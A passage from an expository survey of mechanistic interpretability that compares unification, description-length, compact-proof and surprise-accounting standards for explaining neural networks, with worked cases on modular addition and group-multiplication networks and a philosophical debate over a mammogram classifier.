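The explanation that cites training has the fewest patterns, but it fails step 4. The explanation with the repeat rule is better than six separate rules because it covers the same behaviours with half as many patterns.

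Step 5 creates some difficulty for the repeat rule. Suppose the rule is "if the latest token has occurred before, continue with whatever followed it then". The sentence about Anna begins "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom", so the rule predicts that the next word is "left". If the model doesn't predict "left", the researcher can't exempt this sentence from the rule, because Kitcher forbids selective use. She might instead restrict the rule to cases where the last two tokens have occurred before in the same order. The restricted rule still covers the first four behaviours.

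The tally is still three patterns, although one now has an extra condition. She could add ten more conditions and still call it one pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) raises the same problem with measuring simplicity by counting entities. It isn't always clear what counts as one entity, and a very complicated entity counts the same as a very simple one.

Counting the facts is just as hard, because the count depends on how they are described. If someone describes the first four behaviours as a single behaviour, "repeating earlier text", the explanation uses three patterns for three facts and no longer unifies anything. Counting is therefore useful mainly for comparing explanations of a list of facts that both sides have already agreed on.

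### Co-explanation

Probabilities offer a way to avoid counting patterns. If an explanation really connects several facts, it should make their occurring together less of a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a measure of this from earlier work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo. They define the co-explanation of an explanation E as

co-explanation = log [P(all facts | E) / product of P(each fact | E)]

The numerator is the probability of all the facts together if E is true. The denominator is what that probability would be if the facts were independent.

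Suppose we don't know whether a newly trained model can repeat random words or whether it can repeat phone numbers. On one explanation, training produces a copying mechanism half the time, and both abilities depend entirely on it. The probability of each ability is then 0.5, and so is the probability of both. If the model has both, the score is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. On a rival explanation, the two abilities come from separate mechanisms that arise independently, each half the time. The probability of both is then 0.25, and the score is log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0.

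Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "unification" only for the average of this quantity over the data that the explanation leads us to expect. Unlike co-explanation, which depends on what researchers observed, unification in this sense depends only on the explanation. In the example, the average is also 1 bit, because the copying explanation allows only two outcomes, both abilities or neither, and each scores 1 bit.

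Suppose that a researcher examines the model's internals and finds the copying mechanism. Her improved explanation makes each ability certain, and both together certain, so the score falls from one bit to log₂(1/1) = 0, even though she has learned more about the common cause. Newton's laws would also score zero once we know every planet's mass, position and velocity, because each planet's path would then be certain. A list of every path would score zero too. The measure therefore misses unification by deduction, the kind Kitcher cared about most.

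One could reply that we should apply the measure before filling in the details. While the sun's mass is unknown, we can learn something about one planet's orbit from another's, so Newton's laws get a positive score, which seems right. But the score then depends on how much we leave unspecified.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat co-explanation as only part of an explanation's grade. An explanation's overall fit to the data is the sum of its co-explanation and how well it predicts each fact separately. An explanation that makes everything certain has the best possible fit. The list of paths fits as well as Newton's laws, so we need to consider the length of each explanation to prefer the laws.

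### Description length

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state both the explanation and whatever it fails to predict. For example, addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The sentence "Add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more." has 65 characters, so it takes 520 bits at 8 bits per character.

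If a network gets ten sums wrong, the description must list them. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the sum and 6.8 bits to give the network's answer, or about 205 bits for all ten. The rule with its exceptions then takes about 725 bits, still far fewer than the table. With this simple way of listing errors, the rule and its exceptions stay shorter than the table until the network gets about a third of the sums wrong.

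Unlike co-explanation, description length distinguishes a law from a list. It also increases with errors and with the extra conditions that a count of patterns ignores, and it measures both in the same units.

However, a short description need not be an explanation. In the companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They would call the rule for addition modulo 113 behaviourally faithful to a network that gives the same answers, but explanatorily faithful only if the network's intermediate steps also match the rule.

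### From an explanation to a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to test compression of the mechanism itself, by turning an explanation of how a network works into a mathematical proof that its accuracy is at least some number. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the number close to the true accuracy.

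Each proof combines a calculation, which takes a network's weights and gives a number, with an argument that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever its weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness is the accuracy it guarantees divided by the true accuracy.

We can prove with no effort that a network is at least 0% accurate. We can also find its exact accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. An explanation helps if it lets us prove a tighter bound than these methods would with the same amount of computation. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful to accuracy as possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces the unexplained parts with the worst values they could take, instead of with zero or an average.

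They tested the idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a transformer with a single attention head reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 such models from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found from the weights that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to.

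Checking every input means running the network on 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses only sequences with at most three different numbers. To cover 5, 9, 20, 7, for example, it checks sequences such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, which keep the largest number and the last one and include at most one other. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this kind must get the original sequence right if it gets all the simpler ones right. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so they call it the cubic proof.

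The sub-cubic proofs need even less computation. They use the finding that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size. They group together all numbers well below the largest and consider only the most harmful case in each group. The proof counts the whole group as correct if the model would get that case right, and as wrong otherwise.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) | Numbers left unexplained (approximate) |
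|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many values someone would still have to observe to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points of accuracy and reduces computation by a factor of about four million, which is a good trade-off for a partial explanation. The sub-cubic proof loses much more accuracy for a much smaller saving.

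Gross and colleagues also found some evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. Some proofs approximate the head's attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to a single pattern. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

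A loose guarantee can also result from a clumsy proof. When the researchers used a cruder method of adding up error terms, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. They acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the models, so for now the method is better suited to checking explanations than to finding them.

### The obstacle in larger models

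Any approximation leaves errors, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a calculation has 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 100. Errors that pass through many layers can also multiply. Even in the tiny Max-of-K models, approximating three of the weight matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel.

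Another bottleneck is that a person has to write each proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations of many layers in terms of a single set of features. In a model with 33 million weights, trained on simple stories, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons. Some of the error arose because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total effect on a neuron, and a training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

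Other researchers have settled for guarantees about inputs close to a given one. In pretrained transformers, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a finding about an attention head from one input to all inputs within a bounded distance of it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study sparse autoencoders and a variant called transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation instead of reconstructing its activations. They bound how far these can depart from the original model when someone replaces words with synonyms. In GPT-2 the departure grew in later layers, arguably until meaningful interpretation became impossible. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the bound by about 90%. The software can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model, so they had to construct a separate range at each layer.

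These local guarantees are progress because they apply to pretrained language models. But they concern only how closely an explanation matches the model, not whether it explains many behaviours with a few principles.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that the standard of proof is too strict because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although everyone would guess so. ARC would allow such guesses. Its "heuristic explanations" assume that a network has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and they can be revised if somebody points out more. On the Max-of-K models, this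 approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

To judge a heuristic explanation, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part is the total improbability of the network features that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second is how unlikely the behaviour remains once we accept the explanation. These correspond to a proof's length and its tightness.

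ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output was equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, this result has 256 bits of surprise. The final gate is an OR, which makes the result less surprising because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise remain.

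| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete pattern means that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of those answers must be TRUE, so the final OR must be TRUE as well. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the full explanation needs it. A researcher who kept only the observations that noticeably lowered the total straight away could easily have thrown it out.

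Surprise accounting also differs from finding the shortest description of the outputs. "Always TRUE" is a very short description, but it doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and only facts about its structure can reduce the surprise.

This test sensibly accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total. A more recent overview by an ARC researcher adds that length alone doesn't measure structure. A random string has no description much shorter than itself, yet we know everything important about it once we know it's random. A related measure, called sophistication, counts only the bits that describe the structure and leaves out those that pick one typical example from many.

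ARC says it fully understands a model when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, shows how hard this is. One network has 10 weights and finds the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation of it has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 cover the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 cover which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions, and 22 cover two near-equalities that hold to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to find such a network.

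The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, ARC worked out what several neurons compute but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC thinks an estimate as efficient as testing the network on random inputs would be a major breakthrough. By this standard, researchers have fully explained hardly anything, though the standard is much stricter than the one most people would apply.

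### One behaviour or several

Even a perfect score on one of these tasks would show only that a few patterns cover many inputs to that task. Kitcher judges an explanation by its place in everything we accept, so its patterns should also appear in explanations of other things. The account of Max-of-K would get the same score even if no network used "attend to the largest and copy it" for any other purpose. The account does apply to all 151 models, which is some unification, but they share a design and a task.

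A simple way to measure unification across behaviours is to compare the total length of several explanations stated separately with their length stated together. Suppose that explaining how a model repeats text takes 500 bits, and explaining how it chooses "Anna" takes another 500. If both explanations include the same 300-bit account of induction heads, we need to state that account only once, and the total falls from 1,000 bits to 700.

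Ayonrinde and Jaburi give induction heads as an example of a part that models reuse for many tasks, but they observe that most interpretability methods don't try to explain many phenomena with the same building blocks. The saving can be smaller than it looks, because induction heads play a different role in the name circuit. Describing that difference would use up some of the 300 bits.

### Spurious unification

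Some explanations make definite predictions but can still give a false impression of unification, because they contain details that don't affect those predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is away with Hades. This predicts that winter comes every year and, wrongly, that it comes to the whole Earth at once. But we could replace Demeter with any other god and predict the same thing, whereas changing the tilt of the Earth's axis in the real explanation would change the predicted seasons.

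They call the real explanation "hard to vary", meaning that no small edit would increase the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. A reader can also test an interpretability result by making small edits to it. If a paper claims that a head "tracks important words", and replacing "important" with "relevant" changes nothing, the claim probably doesn't specify in advance which words the head will attend to.

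Conspiracy theories show why a high co-explanation score isn't enough. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe them as "abnormally co-explanatory", because they connect facts that otherwise look unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the problem is their complexity, since they need more and more special assumptions to deal with contrary evidence and to explain why nobody has exposed the plot. A measure based on description length would penalise each of these assumptions.

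Two behaviours can share a label even if different mechanisms produce them. For example, a model could be said to "retrieve information" both when it repeats a phone number and when it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose that ablating the heads that read earlier text stops the model from repeating the number but has no effect on its answer of "Rome". Then the phrase covers two mechanisms and should be counted as two patterns.

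Automatically generated labels for features need particular care, because they usually summarise the inputs that activate a feature. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the most active features for one sentence concern cultivating a pathogen, but after a minor change of wording they concern workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff tested five families of models, comparing the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. The average overlap, where 1 means identical sets, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for these one-word changes, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of this reflects a real change in the underlying model's behaviour, since it also predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word changes. Still, a label that seems to unify many sentences may not extend to others with the same meaning, which is a good reason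 to include paraphrases in step 5.

Unification also doesn't distinguish causes from correlations. Suppose half of all days are hot, and ice cream sales and shark attacks are both high on hot days and low on the rest. "Hot weather raises both" scores 1 bit of co-explanation for a day when both are high. "Something makes shark attacks common on half of all days, and the attacks make people buy ice cream" also scores 1 bit, because it gives the same probabilities. Telling the two explanations apart would take an intervention, as with the barometer and the storm. It would also take an intervention to show that two attention heads are active on the same sentences because both read from a third, rather than because one reads from the other.

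Finally, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The rule for addition modulo 113 takes 520 bits in English, but a programmer can write it as "(a+b)%113", which is nine characters, or 72 bits. In a language with a single word for the entire table, the table would be as short as any rule. Surprise accounting has the same problem. The OR gate adds 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND, but 4 bits if the designer could have chosen any of the 16 possible two-input gates.

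The choice of language matters less when the difference in length is large. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another lengthens a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them, and that length doesn't grow with the number of facts. No ordinary choice of language would make the 87,000-bit table shorter than the rule. But if two rival explanations take 520 and 600 bits, a change of language could easily reverse which one is shorter. Researchers who want to rely on such a small difference should choose the language before they see the facts and count the length of any definitions they add along the way.

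## A worked case: networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have applied both standards most thoroughly to small networks that do arithmetic. One popular task is addition modulo 113, which mathematicians understand completely and for which a computer can easily check every possible input. Yet researchers who studied nearly identical networks have published contradictory explanations, and interventions did not resolve one of these disputes.

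### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

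Nanda's team concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, each hour takes up 30°. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, the algorithm has three steps:

1. It turns the numbers into angles, 240° and 180°, and stores the cosine and sine of each.
2. From these it computes the cosine and sine of the total, 420°, which points the same way as 60°. It uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
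3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and 60°. The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer scores 0.13 more than the next-best answers here, but with 113 numbers on the circle the gap would be only 0.0015. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation with the numbers in a different order around the circle. If each step is 150° instead of 30°, the answer 2 again scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 now score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives the right answer a total of 2, its neighbours 0 and every other answer at most 1.

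Each arrangement has a frequency *k*, the number of times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 up to the modulus. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the logit of each answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum over them:

logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Much of the evidence for this algorithm involves no intervention. The weights that encode the input numbers contain only six substantial frequencies, including the five that later parts of the network use. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. The formula above accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits are especially informative. They respond to almost nothing except ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, so anything else the neurons compute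 can have little effect on the answer.

Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network. Ablating any of the five frequencies in the logits considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while ablating everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than guessing.

These ablations show that the network depends on five frequencies and little else, but not how it combines two numbers at a given frequency. The researchers inferred that from the weights and from how closely their formulas fitted the activations.

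The algorithm also helps to explain why accuracy jumped so late. Throughout training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network began to rely on them after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before its accuracy on new sums improved. The jump came after about 9,400 passes, as training removed the weights that had memorised individual answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that other researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, and used this explanation to correctly predict two new effects, a partial form of grokking and a reversal in which a network loses its ability to handle new examples. On the unification standard, such predictions count for more than another close fit to the same network.

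### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and found that some networks use a different one. They trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. The network with constant attention could not use attention to multiply one input by the other, as the clock's second step requires. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles.

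The network with constant attention appears to use the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 12-hour circle, 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. So does the midpoint of 0 and 4, which have the same sum. If both numbers are 8, the sum is again 4, but the midpoint lies at 240°, directly opposite. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint, hence the name pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the clock, which adds angles, from the pizza, which adds vectors.

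The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on a circle of 12, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which is nearly zero for such pairs.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock and pizza algorithms by removing all but one circle from each network's encoding of the numbers. Ablating the main frequencies would not have distinguished them, because both algorithms need those frequencies. With one circle left, the accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained 99% of the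 variation in the first network's logits, and the clock formula 75%. Keeping three circles raised the first network's accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither. So the claim that networks learn modular addition by adding angles is true of only some networks trained on the same task.

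### Multiplying shuffles with matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The result of combining three members must not depend on how they are bracketed, one member must leave all the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, in which 0 changes nothing and adding 108 undoes adding 5. The ways of shuffling a row of cards also form a group, but order matters for shuffles, unlike for addition. Swapping the first two cards of A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while doing the swaps in the other order gives C A B.

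In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine shuffles. The main task uses five cards, which can be shuffled in 120 ways. Given two shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Their explanation generalises the clock. A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to every member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm adds angles, as the clock does. For shuffles, the proposed algorithm looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. A candidate's score is the sum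 of the numbers on the diagonal of the final matrix.

With the 4 × 4 representation that the main network mostly relied on, this score is one less than the number of cards that end up in their original places when somebody performs the combined shuffle and then undoes the candidate. Undoing the right candidate puts all five cards back, which gives a score of 4. Undoing a candidate that differs from it by one swap puts only three back, which gives a score of 2.

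Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponded to the product of the two 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to each input's own matrix made no difference. Replacing the relevant activations with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

In Kitcher's terms, this is an argument pattern with blanks for the group and the representation. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that it fitted networks of two designs trained on seven groups. But networks with the same design and training data often learned different representations when they started from different random weights. From the pattern we know what kind of calculation to expect, but we have to look inside each network to see which representations it learned.

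### Multiplying shuffles with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded instead that neurons sort the shuffles into sets called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 shuffles by where they move the first card gives five cosets of 24.

Suppose a neuron helps to check whether two shuffles together move the first card to fifth place. Places one to five have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron assigns the first shuffle the value of the place to which it moves the first card, and the second shuffle the negative of the value of the place from which it moves a card to fifth. It then adds the two numbers. If both places are the second, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and the first card finishes fifth. If the places differ, the sum is not 0. A positive sum activates the neuron, and the network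 can then rule out every answer that moves the first card to fifth place. A negative sum does not activate it, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Similar checks for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

In 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, Stander and colleagues found signs of this pattern in more than 99% of neurons, and most of those neurons took nearly the same value on every shuffle in a coset. Ablating the neurons without the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

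The two accounts disagree about what the neurons compute. Chughtai's team reported that the neurons multiply matrices, and that the team could recover these matrices from the activations. Stander's team found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number recording whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. They regarded the match with larger matrices as a by-product of the cosets.

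The logits could not settle this. On the coset account, a candidate scores well if it shares many cosets with the right answer. Two shuffles share one of the example's cosets for each card they both move to the same place, and the 4 × 4 matrix score also measures the number of these cards.

### Interventions that would have succeeded anyway

Stander's team therefore designed interventions to test details of the coset account. For instance, the account requires the numbers for the two inputs to cancel when their places match, so reversing the sign of one set should prevent the cancellation, while reversing both should not. The results agreed with every prediction.

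Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because cosets come from subgroups (groups contained in the group), and since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are 0 alone and the entire group. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

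| Intervention | Shuffles of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both encodings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. Stander's team had also been surprised that the loss fell when they let neurons respond equally to positive and negative sums, which the matrix account did not predict, but the loss fell in the modulo-53 networks too. Those networks serve as a matched control because they lack exactly the feature that the interventions were supposed to detect. The interventions' success therefore gave the coset account little support, although their failure could have refuted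 it.

### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Five points can be spaced evenly around a sphere in four dimensions, one for each card. Multiplying these points by the 4 × 4 matrix of a shuffle rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Wu's team call such a set of points a ρ-set, where ρ stands for the representation. Each neuron's weights give the positions of points from one of these sets along a single direction.

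Both earlier findings follow from this. The weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai's team observed, and they are constant on cosets because all shuffles that move a point to the same place give the same number. Wu's team proved that a neuron's encoding of an input has both properties only if it comes from a set of points of this kind.

Their account also explains how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts only partly explained. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of points has at least one neuron, and all these neurons measure the points along the same direction. A candidate's score therefore depends only on what remains of it after both inputs are undone. If nothing remains, the candidate is right. So in an idealised network of this kind, all 14,400 pairs of shuffles are versions of a single case.

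The account also explains why networks learn one of the two irreducible 4 × 4 representations of five-card shuffles much more often than the other, which Chughtai's team had been unable to explain. The smallest set of points has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the representations, networks learn those with smaller sets more often. Wu's team derived this without an extra assumption, as Kitcher would want from a unifying explanation.

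### Testing the accounts with proofs

To compare explanations, Wu's team turned them into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than checking every input. Their software builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. It then calculates the maximum difference between the real network's logits and the ideal ones. On any input where the right answer's margin is larger than this difference, the real network must answer correctly.

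They tested 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The proof based on sets of points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

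Wu's team inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their account. In some of these, the neurons measured the points along different directions, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The account did about as well on shuffles of four cards, where 48% of networks did not fit, but worse on even shuffles of five cards, where 78% did not fit.

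The comparison with cosets is less decisive than it looks. Wu's team wrote the coset proof themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They did not report a separate proof for the matrix account, which does not specify how the neurons would carry out the multiplication. Their running times also exclude the time spent finding the sets of points, which sometimes took several attempts.

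All the networks that Wu's team examined had both of the properties that the earlier teams had found, so the older findings apply to every network, though they leave much of the calculation unexplained. The new account describes the whole calculation but applies to only about half of the networks.

### One scheme for clocks and pizzas

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a similar unification for modular addition, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the numbers from 0 to 14 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 form one coset (2, 5, 8, 11 and 14), and those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 form another (4, 9 and 14). Only 14 is in both cosets, so the two remainders together identify it.

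The integers modulo a prime have no useful cosets, but they have approximate ones. A neuron that follows one frequency responds most to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and these numbers form an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a cluster, and a few frequencies together identify it. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper reports that this scheme fitted all the network designs tested, whether they computed their features by clock or by pizza. If that is right, the scheme might also explain why Stander's interventions had similar effects on networks trained modulo 53.

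The scheme's weakness is that it leaves a lot open. By itself, it does not imply that a pizza network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a clock network will not. In Kitcher's terms, it covers more networks with a less stringent pattern. Whether that makes it a better explanation depends on what is being explained. It explains well why either kind of network can find the right sum with only a few frequencies, but not why one kind makes errors that the other does not.

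*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) looks for unity in training rather than in finished networks. It analyses an idealised training process for any finite group and connects the frequencies in modular addition to irreducible representations in general. This could help explain why such features arise. But the idealised network trains on every pair of inputs, so the analysis does not address how real networks learn to handle unseen pairs.

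### Why the lesson is hard to transfer

An intervention separated the clock from the pizza because the two algorithms implied different results, so this case does not show that unification succeeded where difference-making failed. The interventions on shuffling networks were uninformative because they would also have succeeded on networks with a different mechanism. Generality was also not the only reason for the better proofs. The account from Wu's team was both more general and more detailed than its rivals, and the proofs depended on the details because they had to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation left something open.

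These networks are also easier to study than language models in several ways. Wu's team could check all 14,400 inputs in about two seconds, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. Stander's team report that they found the work difficult even with a small network, a thoroughly studied task and existing mathematics for describing the network's activations. Nanda's team note that their networks solve a single task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks. Chughtai's team did not test whether their findings apply to larger models with practical uses.

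The control that exposed the weak interventions is particularly hard to reproduce. Wu's team knew from a theorem that networks trained modulo 53 could not be using exact cosets. Nobody has a theorem that rules out a proposed mechanism for choosing "Anna" over "Tom", so researchers studying that choice have to use weaker controls, such as scrambled labels or untrained networks.

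## Whether trained networks can be explained by a few general patterns

The best account so far of networks that only combine shuffles of five cards fits about half of them. A language model does far more, which gives some reason to doubt that a few general patterns could ever explain it. Philosophers have debated whether such explanations are possible at all, using a medical network as an example.

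### The dispute over a mammogram classifier

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complicated they are. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. It uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design for classifying images. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in a clinical trial it agreed with experts' assessments 90% of the time.

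They apply four accounts of explanation to this network:

- On Hempel's deductive account, we explain one classification by deriving it from the image's pixels, the network's weights and the rule that the network picks the most probable category.
- On Hempel's statistical account, we explain the network's accuracy by showing that its training procedure and data made accurate answers probable.
- On Wesley Salmon's causal account, we explain the classification by tracing the signals that pass between the layers.
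- On the "new mechanist" account, we list the network's parts, say what each does, and show how their arrangement produces the classification.

Adding weights makes all these explanations longer, but a long deduction or a complicated mechanism can still explain a network's behaviour. Erasmus and his co-authors call this the indefeasibility thesis. They think complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and that interpretability methods help by turning it into one that people understand more easily.

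Some philosophers would reject the deduction from the weights as an explanation. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) sets out conditions meant to suit many accounts of explanation, and one is that an explanation contains no irrelevant information. A list of the exact values of all the classifier's weights may fail this condition, because many of the weights could presumably change a little without affecting the category of a given image. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a deductive explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still an explanation.

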